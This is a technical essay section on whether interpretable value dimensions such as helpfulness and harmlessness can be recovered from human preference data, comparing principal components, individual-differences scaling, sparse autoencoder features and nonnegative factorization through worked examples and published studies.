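Each person's weighted totals fill one row of a table with a column for every answer. Even many rows may not reveal the two qualities, because the same table has other explanations, as the example below shows for two people, Dora and Emil. Disagreement about the answers suggests only that people weight something differently.

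| | Helpful | Harmless | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| A's lead | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dora's weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Emil's weight | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Dora's log-odds of preferring A are 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 with the original scores and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 with the sum and difference. Emil's are −0.6 either way. Both pairs of dimensions therefore give Dora an 82% chance of choosing A and Emil a 35% chance.

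The new weights are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones. This rule works for any person and any answer, so adding more people or answers would not favour one account over the other. The sum could plausibly be overall quality, and the difference could be boldness, which Dora likes and Emil dislikes.

Besides the sum and difference, any other reversible change of coordinates works too, as long as we apply the inverse change to everyone's weights. With k dimensions, this leaves k² numbers we can choose freely, or 4 for two dimensions and 361 for nineteen. If we know who chose what, we can tell how many dimensions we need to fit the table and separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, but we still can't tell which directions are helpfulness and harmlessness.

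### Principal components as a convention

Principal component analysis, the method that summarised the tailor's measurements, always returns directions at right angles to each other. If no two directions have the same variance, they are unique apart from their signs.

But this is a convention, and it can select the wrong dimensions. Suppose people really do judge answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, that both scores have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is −0.3. The first principal component is then the difference between the two, with a variance of 1.3, and the second is their sum, with a variance of 0.7. Any other nonzero correlation would give the same two directions, though a positive one would put the sum first. If we rescaled harmlessness so that its scores doubled, without changing anyone's preferences, the first component would instead lie within 11° of harmlessness.

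Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied principal component analysis to about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by GPT models, without using the raters' identities. For each comparison, they ran both answers through a frozen model and subtracted the rejected answer's hidden state from the chosen one's. They then calculated the principal components of these differences. Each component is a direction in the space of hidden states, so it can score any answer. A model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 scoring rules, which the researchers call heads.

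The components depend little on which answers people chose. If z is the difference for one comparison, the method uses the pairwise products of z's entries. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves these products unchanged. People's choices can therefore affect the components only through the average difference, and only if the program subtracts that average first. The components mainly describe how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, whichever one people preferred.

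Luo and colleagues motivate the method by deriving an approximate link between principal components and Bradley-Terry training, assuming that the differences average zero. The link actually runs in the opposite direction. If x is the chosen answer's lead in score and is small, the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is approximately

−0.69 + x/2 − x²/8

When the leads average zero, the middle term disappears and the last term penalises variation. Among directions of equal length, training would then favour the one along which answers vary least, whereas principal component analysis puts the direction of greatest variation first. The method therefore has to be justified by its results.

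### Naming a hundred heads

To find out what the heads represented, Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on groups of questions with known themes, such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour. They matched each theme to the head with the highest accuracy on its questions. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma version, head 9 was right on 96.4% of the humour questions, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single-score head.

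This result is too good to be luck, because each theme had more than 80 questions, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random on 80 questions would get about 64% right. But a head's success on one theme doesn't show that the theme is the right name for that head. Head 9 was also tied for best on user-friendliness, and head 12 was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

Another test checked whether the heads could adapt to a new theme. A program gave more weight to the heads that predicted five examples well, then predicted the remaining choices. The table shows the overall percentage it got right.

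| Method | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| 100 principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The principal components did best with both models, gaining 18.6 points over the single head with Gemma and 8.7 with Llama. But one set of random directions gained 13.4 points with Gemma, and there is no reason to expect random directions to represent values. Part of the gain therefore comes from having many directions and five examples for choosing among them, which the single head didn't have. With Llama, random directions gained at most 3.1 points.

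The components pass the first test only by convention. The themed questions partly carry out the third test, since other researchers had labelled them independently. To complete it, Luo and colleagues would need to check each head's name on new questions, against the best of 100 random directions. They acknowledge that they did not examine each head by hand and that their method doesn't control what a head means. They also did not edit answers to see which heads' scores changed.

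### Why similarity judgments can fix the axes

Psychologists encountered the same problem of interchangeable axes decades earlier, in multidimensional scaling. In this method, people judge how similar pairs of items are, and a program places similar items close together on a map. Rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged, so its axes have no meaning of their own.

In 1970 Doug Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method for fitting a model that removes this freedom. Willem Heiser's 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society credits the model itself to an earlier paper by C. B. Horan. Researchers had usually averaged the judgments of different people. In individual-differences scaling, everyone shares the same dimensions, but each person gives them different weights:

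squared distance for one person = w1 × (h(A) − h(B))² + w2 × (s(A) − s(B))²

Replacing the two dimensions with their sum and difference no longer works. If A leads B by u on the sum and by v on the difference, the squared distance becomes

¼(w1 + w2)(u² + v²) + ½(w1 − w2)uv

The model can't include the last term, which multiplies the two new dimensions together. For Dora, u is 1 and v is 3, so the squared distance is 3.75 + 0.75 = 4.5. Without the last term, it would incorrectly be 3.75. The term disappears only for someone who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally.

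Rebaudo, Llanos and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing*, give the general argument for why the axes can't be rotated. Each person's weights stretch or shrink the map along its axes. After a rotation, the same stretching would run diagonally across the new axes, but the model only allows stretching along them. An analyst can still reorder or reverse the axes, shift the map or change an axis's units, because none of these changes mixes the dimensions.

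The axes are unique only under certain conditions:

- People share the same dimensions and differ only in how much weight they give each one.
- For every two dimensions, at least two people weight them in different proportions.
- No dimension is a combination of the others across the items in the study.

The second condition explains why averaging is harmful. If everyone gave helpfulness twice the weight of harmlessness, we could stretch the map to make the weights equal and then rotate it freely. Averaging over many people creates the same problem because it leaves only one set of weights.

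Rebaudo and colleagues studied how the brains of 28 people, half of them native speakers, responded to the four tones of Mandarin Chinese. They used distances between brain responses instead of judgments. Earlier studies suggest that people distinguish the tones mainly by the height and direction of their pitch. Researchers can measure both from the sound and use them to check the dimensions independently, although with only four tones, a dimension could match pitch height by chance.

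### What choices would have to contain

Personal weights fix the axes in a distance model because distances involve squares. They don't fix the axes in the earlier formula for preferences, which only multiplies helpfulness and harmlessness by weights and adds the results, so changing a person's weights can offset any change of coordinates.

Some models of preference use distances. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it, and that everyone measures distance in the same way. It proves how much data would determine both the ideal points and the shared measure of distance. With two features and ten people, it takes at least six items and 23 comparisons, even if each comparison reveals exactly how much closer one item is. The features of every item must be known in advance, so the axes get their meaning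 from the features rather than from the choices, just as ArmoRM's axes get theirs from ratings.

Choices could help determine unknown axes if each person had an ideal point and their own weights on distance along each axis. For example, one reader might strongly dislike answers that are too long or too short, while another barely notices length but is particular about tone. The formula for such preferences contains squared terms, so rotating the axes would again produce terms that the model forbids. Developers could also ask raters how similar two answers are.

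Either approach needs people to differ in a consistent way. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how much people differ in the way an answer's features affect the rewards they give it. The estimates were clearly above zero for the answer's coherence and its similarity to the person's self-description, but compatible with no difference for informational density, expressions of caution and markers of viewpoint. Asking people what matters to them may not reveal how much weight they give each feature. In the same study, concrete feedback from a person's other conversations predicted their rewards better than sliders on which they had set the importance of each quality, at least when the researchers matched the sliders to features of the answers.

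The same person can also rate the same answer inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for such cases, so the count doesn't show how common they are. If a person's weights change between ratings, a model with fixed weights could fit the change as an extra dimension.

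### Features that are usually absent

Another way to choose among equivalent fits is to prefer the one with the most zeros. Suppose two answers are equally harmless but one is more helpful by 2 points. They differ by 2 and 0 on helpfulness and harmlessness, but by 2 and 2 on the sum and difference of those scores. If many pairs differ in only one quality, a method that favours zeros will choose helpfulness and harmlessness as the dimensions. If nearly every pair differs in both, as A and B do, this preference gives little reason to choose them.

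Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *What's In My Human Feedback?* to describe seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they converted each answer's text into a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, described each difference using 32 features, about four of them nonzero. A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. A second model applied each description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that significantly matched their features.

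The researchers used people's choices only in the last step, to measure how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. In LMArena votes, formatting with headings and lists raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31.

The features predicted choices fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the first answer won than to a random case in which it lost. Guessing would give 0.5.

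The researchers also compared the features with the reasons that some raters in one dataset, Community Alignment, had written for preferring an answer. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features. The difference is good evidence that the features capture some of the reasons people give, but many of the matches must come from descriptions broad enough to fit almost anything. Three outside researchers also judged 47 features that significantly predicted preferences, and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

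This is more evidence about meaning than anyone has reported for the planes of the General Preference Model, and it largely satisfies the third test. But most of the features are not values, if values are criteria that stay the same across situations. Jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, another of the datasets. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described their politics as centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model might wrongly learn that people dislike the subject.

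The method is also poorly suited to finding honesty. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent a text are unlikely to encode whether it is true. Truthfulness is also hard to identify with other sparse models. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features that best separated truthful from untruthful answers in one benchmark, but only four directly concern whether a statement is correct. Others, such as one for jokes and pranks and one for concluding remarks, may help predict truthfulness without representing it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) names features by showing GPT-4o the texts that activate them. One feature supposedly represents ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, but its name describes what the texts have in common, so the feature might respond to the subject of ethics rather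 than to ethical behaviour.

Movva and colleagues came closest to the fourth test in an experiment on refusals. They found LMArena votes in which people had preferred unsafe content to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of those where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered votes answered 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 correctly, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original votes. Guessing would give 25%. Reversing the votes hardly affected the model's other abilities, so the researchers had used the feature to pick out the votes that mattered for safety. But they changed the votes, not the answers, and caution that their features may not cause people's preferences. To test a formatting feature, they could turn an answer's paragraphs into bullet points without changing the words, then ask new raters to choose.

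Raters in Community Alignment differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points. Most disliked paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred them. Learning each person's weight for this one feature from 16 conversations improved the AUC by up to 1.1 points. These personal weights have a clear meaning because the feature had a name before the researchers estimated the weights.

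### Dimensions without negative numbers

Forbidding negative numbers also rules out some equivalent fits. If nobody can have a negative weight, the sum and difference in the earlier example are no longer acceptable dimensions, because Emil's weight for the difference is −0.4. But "what Dora wants" and "what Emil wants" would still be acceptable. Dora's weights would be 1 and 0, Emil's would be 0 and 1, and each answer's two scores would be its total for Dora and its total for Emil.

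*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version to judgments of similarity. Each item has a list of numbers, none negative. The similarity of two items is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products. Rotating all the lists together leaves the similarities unchanged but usually makes some numbers negative. If each dimension has at least one item that belongs to it alone, we can only reorder the dimensions. But if there are two dimensions and every item lies between 30° and 60° on the map, we can still rotate the items by up to 30° either way without making any number negative.

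Simulations support this reasoning. When the researchers generated similarities from known dimensions, the method recovered those dimensions accurately if most items belonged to only a few of them, and less accurately as the dimensions overlapped more.

The method also did well on stability. Mahner and colleagues refitted the model to each of their real datasets from 30 random starting points, and the dimensions' reliability was always above 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The datasets included people's judgments of pictures, brain recordings and word associations, but no preferences.

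Their comparisons with independent human judgments are impressive. In the largest behavioural dataset, people picked the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times, and the fitted similarities correlated at 0.90 with separate ratings of 48 objects. In the word data, weighted combinations of the dimensions predicted ratings of nine properties, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. But rotating the axes would not change the fitted similarities, and the weights in a combination could adjust to the rotation, so these results support the map as a whole and not its individual axes. The evidence for the axes comes from the simulations, the repeated fits and the researchers' own inspection, which found dimensions such as living versus non-living things.

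The number of dimensions is less certain. The method used 35 for the odd-one-out judgments and an earlier model used 66, but the two predicted new judgments almost equally well (63.97% and 64.12%). Mahner and colleagues warn that extra dimensions can look meaningful even when they reflect only noise.

This method can't use a log-odds matrix directly, because every positive entry has a matching negative entry of the same size. To apply it to chatbots, researchers could show people three answers to the same question and ask which is the odd one out. The resulting dimensions would describe how people tell answers apart, which may not be what they care about. For example, a reader might see two answers as very different because one has bullet points, but choose between them only on accuracy.
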